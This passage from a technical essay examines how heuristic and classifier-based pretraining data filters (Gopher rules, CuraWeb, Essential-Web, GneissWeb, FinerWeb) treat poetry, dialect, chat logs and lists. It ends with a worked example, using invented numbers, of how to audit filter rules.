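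The exemption covers little of the writing this debate is mostly about. A poem, a chat log or a page in Patois is unlikely to get a high rating for classroom use, so it would still have to pass the filters.

### Larger models and longer training

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* is one of the few papers to test a Gopher rule by itself. Its experiments include a corpus that had passed only the stop-word filter, as well as corpora filtered with several complete sets of rules. The unfiltered pool reached the lowest loss of all, 3.37, with a model of 1 billion parameters, so even the stop-word filter alone gave no advantage at that size.

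The unfiltered text gave better results only when the model was large enough and trained for enough steps. Otherwise the filtered text was better, which agrees with the results from Gopher, FineWeb and FLUX. A plausible explanation is that junk takes up training time that a small, briefly trained model needs for better text, while a larger model can learn to predict junk without getting much worse at everything else.

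*Nemotron-CC* reports a similar result for its 8-billion-parameter models, where filtering made almost no difference to the average benchmark score. But it used different filters and benchmarks, and two studies are too few to show at what model size the benefit disappears.

### Why the other rules remain untested

Nobody can test every combination of rules, since the 21 Gopher limits alone allow about two million. Switching off one rule at a time would be feasible with small models. Penedo and colleagues tested 16 new rules individually in much this way, but they kept the Gopher rules in place throughout. With large models, even this takes a lot of computing. One of the 8-billion-parameter runs took about 41,000 hours of GPU time, half as much as all of the 70-odd models trained for FineWeb combined.

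The word-length rule rejects less than 1% of English web pages, so its effect on an average score would probably be too small to detect. The same is true of the rules on bullets and symbols. A developer who drops one of these rules is unlikely to see benchmark scores change, even if the rule was helping.

### Losses that the averages can't show

The nine benchmarks in FLUX are all multiple-choice tests on subjects such as science, physical common sense and social situations. None of them measures whether a model can continue a poem, follow a conversation in a chat log or understand Jamaican Patois, so a model could get much worse at all three without its scores falling.

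If a poetry test were added as the tenth benchmark, a ten-point loss on it would lower the average by only one point, about as much as FineWeb's three extra rules raised it. Developers would have to look at the poetry score separately to see the loss.

Equal token budgets can hide a loss as well. Suppose FLUX's document filters removed 30% of the text on lyrics pages while removing 44.8% of all text. Lyrics would then make up a larger share of what remained, by a factor of 0.70 / 0.552, or 1.27. In a short test, the model trained on filtered text would read 27% more lyrics than the other model, and might well predict them better. The harm would appear only in a run long enough to use up the corpus, where 30% of the lyrics would be missing. (A type of writing that the filters remove almost completely, such as consistently spelled Patois, would lose out in both cases.)

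The Gopher, FineWeb, FLUX and Nemotron-CC papers do not report how models trained on filtered and unfiltered text compare on poetry, dialect or chat, so they provide no direct evidence of whether filtering makes models worse at the kinds of writing the rules reject.

The nearest evidence in these papers concerns a classifier. Penedo and colleagues found that a model trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on average than one trained on FineWeb, scoring 37% rather than 33% on MMLU and 57% rather than 46% on ARC, a set of school science questions. It was also better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code, but worse at predicting posts on Reddit and the message board 4chan, and tweets in African American English. Selecting text by a standard that suits the benchmarks can improve the average score while making a model worse at informal writing and dialect.

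Such a hidden loss can be large. When Shao and colleagues removed bilingual pages, translation became much worse, but performance on most other tasks hardly changed.

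## Can the rules be changed to keep this writing, and what else gets in?

Developers can loosen or drop any of the Gopher rules, and several recent projects have done so. Looser limits bring back some of the rejected writing, especially chat logs and lists, but they also let in more junk. Developers usually remove that junk with a trained classifier, which may reject some of the same writing for different reasons.

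### How CuraWeb changed the limits

*CuraWeb*, from the Chinese company Meituan, describes such a revision in detail. The team wanted to stop the rules from discarding mathematics and science pages, whose formulas contain few ordinary words. It ran each rule on sampled pages and used a language model and manual checks to measure the rule's precision, the share of rejected pages that deserved rejection. The paper doesn't give the sample size or the precision of individual rules.

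| Rule | Original limit | CuraWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum length | 50 words | 25 words |
| Symbol-to-word ratio | 0.1 | 0.38 |
| Alphabetic share | 80% | 26% |
| Bullet-line fraction | 90% | removed |
| Ellipsis-line fraction | 30% | removed |
| Maximum text length | 10,000 (unit not given) | removed |
| Word-length rule | minimum of 3 | unclear |
| Stop-word rule | at least 2 | unclear |
| Repetition rules | Gopher's | unchanged |

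The paper contradicts itself about the two rules marked "unclear". Its main table includes a limit on median word length and a minimum number of required words among the removed rules. An appendix does the same, but it also includes a mean word length of 3 to 10 and a minimum of two stop words among the retained rules. Perhaps the team's software had two versions of each rule and the team deleted one. That would fit the team's description of the deleted stop-word rule as "redundant", but it would mean that a stop-word rule still applies.

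Pages that a classifier labels as mathematics, science or code skip the rules altogether and go straight to the trained filter.

### How much more text did CuraWeb keep?

The revised rules kept 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion documents, or 87.3% by the paper's count. The original thresholds would have kept 12.7 billion, or 32.6%. The team concludes that the traditional rules remove too much useful text.

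CuraWeb's version of the original rules kept only 32.6% of pages, which is surprisingly low. Lucy and colleagues found that the Gopher rules rejected just 27.7% of English pages. The two studies used different pages, but their rules may also differ. CuraWeb's limit of 10,000 is not one of Gopher's. The paper also calls the alphabetic measure a "character ratio", whereas Gopher counts words that contain a letter. If the software divided letters by all characters, including spaces, the ferry paragraph would score 235 / 302, or 78%, and fail the 80% limit. Under Gopher's rule it scores 100%. If the baseline rejects ordinary prose in this way, the comparison would exaggerate how much more writing any revised rules keep.

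The exemption also accounts for part of the 87.3%. After the rule stage, about 6.7 billion of the remaining documents (19.7%) were science pages. If all of them were exempt, the rules rejected about 15% of the documents they checked.

The team reports a precision of 90% for the revised rules, and says that they kept 90% to 95% of the high-quality documents in its sample. At that precision, about 490 million of the 4.9 billion rejections were mistakes. If those mistakes are the missing 5% to 10% of high-quality documents, the whole pool contained only 4.9 to 9.8 billion of them, at most a quarter of the total. Most of the documents that passed would then be mediocre or worse, so a high retention rate isn't an achievement in itself. (This assumes that both figures use the same standard of quality.)

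An overall precision of 90% is also almost no evidence of how often the rules wrongly reject rare kinds of writing. If the rules had rejected a million good poems, those poems would make up 0.02% of all rejections.

### Which writing would pass the new limits?

The next table applies two sets of limits to texts from earlier sections. The CuraWeb columns cover both readings of its paper and treat the alphabetic limit as a share of words. The last column uses the limits from *Essential-Web v1.0*, which keeps the 50-word minimum but has much looser repetition limits and no stop-word rule.

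| Text | CuraWeb without word-length and stop-word rules | CuraWeb with them | Essential-Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Red Wheelbarrow" alone | reject | reject | reject |
| First stanza of *To a Mouse* | keep | keep | reject |
| Villanelle with exact refrains | reject | reject | keep |
| Song with a four-line chorus printed three times | reject | reject | keep |
| Chat log: time, name, two words | keep | depends on stop words | depends on English score |
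| Ingredient list with hyphens | keep | reject | reject |
| 67 words of consistently spelled Patois | keep | reject | depends on English score |
| List of football seasons | reject | reject | reject |
| Index of years in politics | reject | reject | reject |

CuraWeb's limits help chat logs most. In a log with a time, a name and a two-word message on each line, 75% of the words contain a letter, well above the new minimum of 26%. Channel names no longer get a log rejected either, because one hash sign per line keeps the ratio of hash signs to words below the limit of 0.38, however short the message is.

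CuraWeb doesn't help songs and villanelles, because it kept every repetition limit. Whether CuraWeb accepts the ingredient list and the Patois text depends entirely on the two rules that the paper describes inconsistently.

The lower minimum length saves limericks and single stanzas, but it makes the way software counts repetition more important. The most frequent four-word sequence may account for at most 16% of a document's characters, and four words are 16% of the words in a 25-word document. Software that counts a sequence even when it occurs only once would therefore reject most texts near the new minimum. The Burns stanza passes only if the software ignores sequences that don't repeat.

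The same changes also let in junk. A 40-word advert with 15 hashtags now passes the symbol limit, which previously allowed it at most four. A price list can pass when nearly three-quarters of it is numbers. Login pages and shopping baskets, which the Thai team found among documents of under 200 words, need only 25 words to pass. If the stop-word rule is also removed, a list of product names can pass as long as it isn't too repetitive.

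### CuraWeb's trained filter

The team expected this junk and relied on a trained classifier to remove it. The classifier scores each document for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and rejects it if any score is low. This reduced the corpus from 34.2 to 23.2 billion documents. (The paper gives the reduction as both 31.9% and 24.8%, but its document counts support the higher figure.) The classifier therefore rejected about 11 billion documents, more than twice as many as the loosened rules did, so most of CuraWeb's filtering moved from the rules to the classifier.

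GPT-4o scored 500,000 training documents, and a model with 300 million parameters learned to imitate its scores. GPT-4o was instructed to lower the writing score for "obvious errors in spelling, grammar, or punctuation". The classifier might recognise Patois, or it might count "di" and "fi" as spelling mistakes. The paper reports no test of this, but it does report that the filter removed pages from online communities and games at well above the average rate, mainly for formatting problems such as fragmented sentences. Chat logs admitted under the new limits could easily fail this filter.

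On the paper's knowledge scale, the documents' average score fell from 0.675 before filtering to 0.400 after. If the two samples are comparable, the discarded documents averaged about 1.26, roughly three times the average for those the filter kept. The paper doesn't explain the drop, and the table may contain an error.

A later filter can also remove poems. After removing duplicates, the team adds up each document's scores for knowledge, educational value, practical helpfulness and reasoning, and drops any document with a total of 1 or less, which could include a good love poem that scores zero on all four.

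### What CuraWeb's benchmark gain measures

*CuraWeb* reports an average of 48.07% on ten benchmarks for a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens. The same model scored 46.25% when trained on DCLM, the best of the four other corpora in the comparison. The 1.82-point gain comes from the whole pipeline, which also removes documents that are close in meaning to others and samples informative documents more often.

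About 90% of CuraWeb's gain over DCLM comes from three tests: MMLU, its harder version MMLU-Pro, and GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. On Winogrande, which tests everyday reasoning about pronouns, CuraWeb scored 2.6 points lower than DCLM. This pattern fits a corpus that favours mathematics, science and educational text, and is not evidence that rescued chat logs or lists helped.

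One experiment comes closer to testing the filters, but the paper describes it confusingly. It reports that the full filtering pipeline kept roughly twice as much text as rules alone, with a similar benchmark score. Adding a classifier can't increase the amount of text, so the comparison is presumably with the original, stricter rules. Those kept 12.7 billion documents, and the full pipeline kept 23.2 billion, 1.8 times as many. If so, loosening the rules and adding a classifier left accuracy about the same, which is useful for a developer who is short of text.

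### Exemptions and limits by subject

*Essential-Web v1.0* also protects mathematics and code, but its exemption is narrower than CuraWeb's. Every document must have at least 50 words and pass the repetition limits. A document with a high enough score for mathematics or code then skips four further tests, which reject a document if:

- more than 95% of its words are different from one another
- more than 60% of its words contain no letters
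- it contains more than ten words from a blocklist
- its English score is below 0.6

This helps a page full of equations but not a 40-word proof. Poems, songs and lists benefit more from the limits that apply to all documents. In the song with three choruses, repeated lines make up 33% of the text even if the software counts the first chorus, which is below the 50% limit for repeated ten-word sequences. The villanelle's repeated lines make up 42% of its text, below the limits of 54% to 60% for repeated sequences of five to eight words.

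The test for different words partly replaces the stop-word rule. A list of 60 product words, 58 of them different, fails because its share of different words is 97%, while ordinary prose of that length repeats words such as "the". The test doesn't require English spelling, so a Patois page that repeats "di" can pass it, though the English score may still reject the page. A spam page that repeats some keywords but not whole phrases can also get through.

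Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *GneissWeb*, set limits by subject in a different way. They reduced FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to about 10 trillion for IBM, and used more lenient limits for science, education, technology and medicine. These limits apply to two new measures, readability and the number of tokens per character. The readability score is

(words + words of at most three characters) / sentences

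and a lower score means easier text. The ferry paragraph has 60 words, 30 of them short, in four sentences, so it scores 22.5. An 80-word chat log without a single full stop counts as one sentence and scores at least 80. Unpunctuated poems and lists have the same problem, and none of them belongs to a subject with lenient limits.

A document that fails the readability test can still be kept, because it needs to pass only one of the two measures. It must also pass at least one of two classifiers. One was trained on instructions and popular explanations from Reddit, and the other on synthetic textbooks, blog posts and stories, along with pages that a language model had rated as educational. A clear recipe or a short story might well pass one of them, but a bare ingredient list probably wouldn't.

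The either-or design is a sensible way to avoid rejecting a page over one unusual measurement. However, GneissWeb applies it only to documents that have already passed FineWeb's filters, including the Gopher rules, so it can't recover anything those rules rejected. Its benchmark gain is also weak evidence that the subject-specific limits help. A model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 2.1 points higher when trained on GneissWeb than on FineWeb, but removing repeated passages had raised the score by 1.4 points in a separate test.

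That removal step could help songs pass the repetition rules if a developer ran it first. It deletes later copies of any passage of at least 50 tokens and keeps the first, so a song with a long chorus would lose the repeats and keep its verses. A four-line chorus of 24 words is probably too short to qualify, so the developer would need to lower the minimum.

### Judging lines instead of documents

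Deleting only the bad lines, as FLUX also does, avoids losing a whole page because of a menu or a row of symbols. Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025), in *FinerWeb-10BT*, used the language model GPT-4o mini to label each of 328,472 lines from 20,000 FineWeb documents as clean or give a reason for rejecting it. After they corrected some of the labels, 86% of the lines were labelled clean. They then trained a smaller classifier to score the lines of a 10-billion-token sample.

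This approach suits pages that mix good text with clutter. The calligraphy book's table of contents fails the Gopher rules because more than a hundred of its lines contain a vertical bar. Deleting those lines would leave about 130 words that pass. But FinerWeb-10BT also starts from FineWeb, so as built it can't recover that file.

It could also damage some of the writing that FineWeb kept. The most common reasons for rejecting a line included "informal language", "spelling errors", "incomplete sentence", "personal opinion" and "emotional content". Much verse, dialect and chat fits at least one of those descriptions. GPT-4o mini received up to 15 consecutive lines at a time, but the smaller classifier classifies each line separately, so it can't use the surrounding lines to identify a two-word fragment as part of a poem. It also misclassified 9% of the clean lines in its test set. At that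 rate, a poem of 38 lines, the average on the Poetry Foundation's website, would lose three or four good lines and might no longer make sense.

The evidence that the method helps is limited. Henriksson and colleagues trained models with only 124 million parameters and tested them on a single benchmark, HellaSwag. The models trained with 8% or 25% of the text removed scored slightly higher than the model trained on all of it, and reached its best score about a third sooner. Two people mostly agreed with GPT-4o mini's labels on 50 documents, but they could see the labels while judging, which probably made agreement more likely.

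### Should classifiers replace the rules?

A classifier can often use the words on a page to distinguish a chat log from a table of prices, which a rule that counts letters can't do if both contain the same share of numbers. Developers can also correct a classifier by adding examples. If it rejects too many poems, they can label more poems as good and retrain it, without admitting every page that has short lines.

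But classifiers can be biased too. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) found that widely used quality classifiers respond to a page's presentation as well as its content, and that the one classifier tested by subject favours some subjects over others. Human raters also gave pages lower scores than the language model whose judgements such classifiers learn from. A developer who replaces the rules with such a classifier may therefore replace a bias towards ordinary sentences with one towards encyclopedic sentences. Deas and colleagues' results for African American Language also suggest that classifiers favour some kinds of writing.

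Classifiers also take more computation than the Gopher rules, which need only simple counting. *Essential-Web v1.0* used about 90,000 GPU-hours to label 23.6 billion documents by subject, type and quality.

A classifier is probably more useful here for checking only the documents that the rules reject. The developer would restore those it classifies as good, which could correct the rules' mistakes without rejecting anything else. The classifier would still need training examples of poems, dialect and chat, since one trained to find textbooks would restore mostly textbooks.

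### How to audit the rules

Developers can check the effect of a change on their own data before they commit to it. A practical audit has five steps:

1. Run every rule on every document in a large sample, even after a document has failed one. Save the measured values as well as the verdicts, so that nobody has to process the text again to try a new limit.
2. Sort the rejected documents by text type, and sample each type separately. A simple random sample would contain too few poems or dialect pages to judge. Essential AI's labelling model has categories for creative writing, comment sections and question forums, and at the published speed it could label a million documents in about four GPU-hours. It has no category for dialect, so those pages need another source, such as a collection checked by speakers.
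3. Ask at least two people to judge each sampled document without seeing which rule rejected it. Speakers of a dialect should judge pages written in it.
4. Judge a sample of the accepted documents too. Fifty good poems among the rejections would be a serious loss if the rules kept another fifty, and a minor one if they kept 10,000.
5. For several limits, report the number of good documents still rejected and the number of junk documents admitted, separately for each text type.

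Because the samples overrepresent rare types, the totals need weighting. If a type has N rejected documents and readers judge g of a sample of n to be good, the estimated number of good documents of that type is N × g / n. If readers judge 10% of a 200-document sample to be good, the margin of error is about four percentage points.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. A pipeline checks length, then the alphabetic share, then stop words, and rejects 10,000 documents. A log that records only the first failure attributes 5,000 rejections to length, 3,000 to the alphabetic-word rule and 2,000 to the stop-word rule. The full record for the 5,000 documents that passed the length rule looks like this:

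| Rules failed | Documents | Good documents (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabetic-word rule only | 700 | 280 |
| Stop-word rule only | 2,000 | 300 |
| Both | 2,300 | 690 |

Dropping the alphabetic-word rule would restore only 700 documents, not the 3,000 one might infer from the log. Dropping either rule alone would save about 300 good documents, while dropping both would save 1,270, because more than half of the good documents fail both.

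The developer then tries several limits, again with invented results:

| Stop-word rule | Minimum alphabetic share | Good documents still rejected | Chat logs among them | Junk documents admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 80% | 1,270 | 400 | 0 |
| off | 80% | 970 | 350 | 1,700 |
| off | 60% | 320 | 60 | 2,250 |
| off | 40% | 70 | 10 | 2,900 |
| off | 26% | 20 | 0 | 3,350 |

With the stop-word rule off, lowering the alphabetic minimum from 80% to 60% saves 650 good documents and admits 550 junk ones. Lowering it from 40% to 26% saves only 50 more good documents and admits another 450 junk ones. A developer might stop at 60%, or go down to 40% if chat logs mattered a lot and a later classifier could remove the extra junk.
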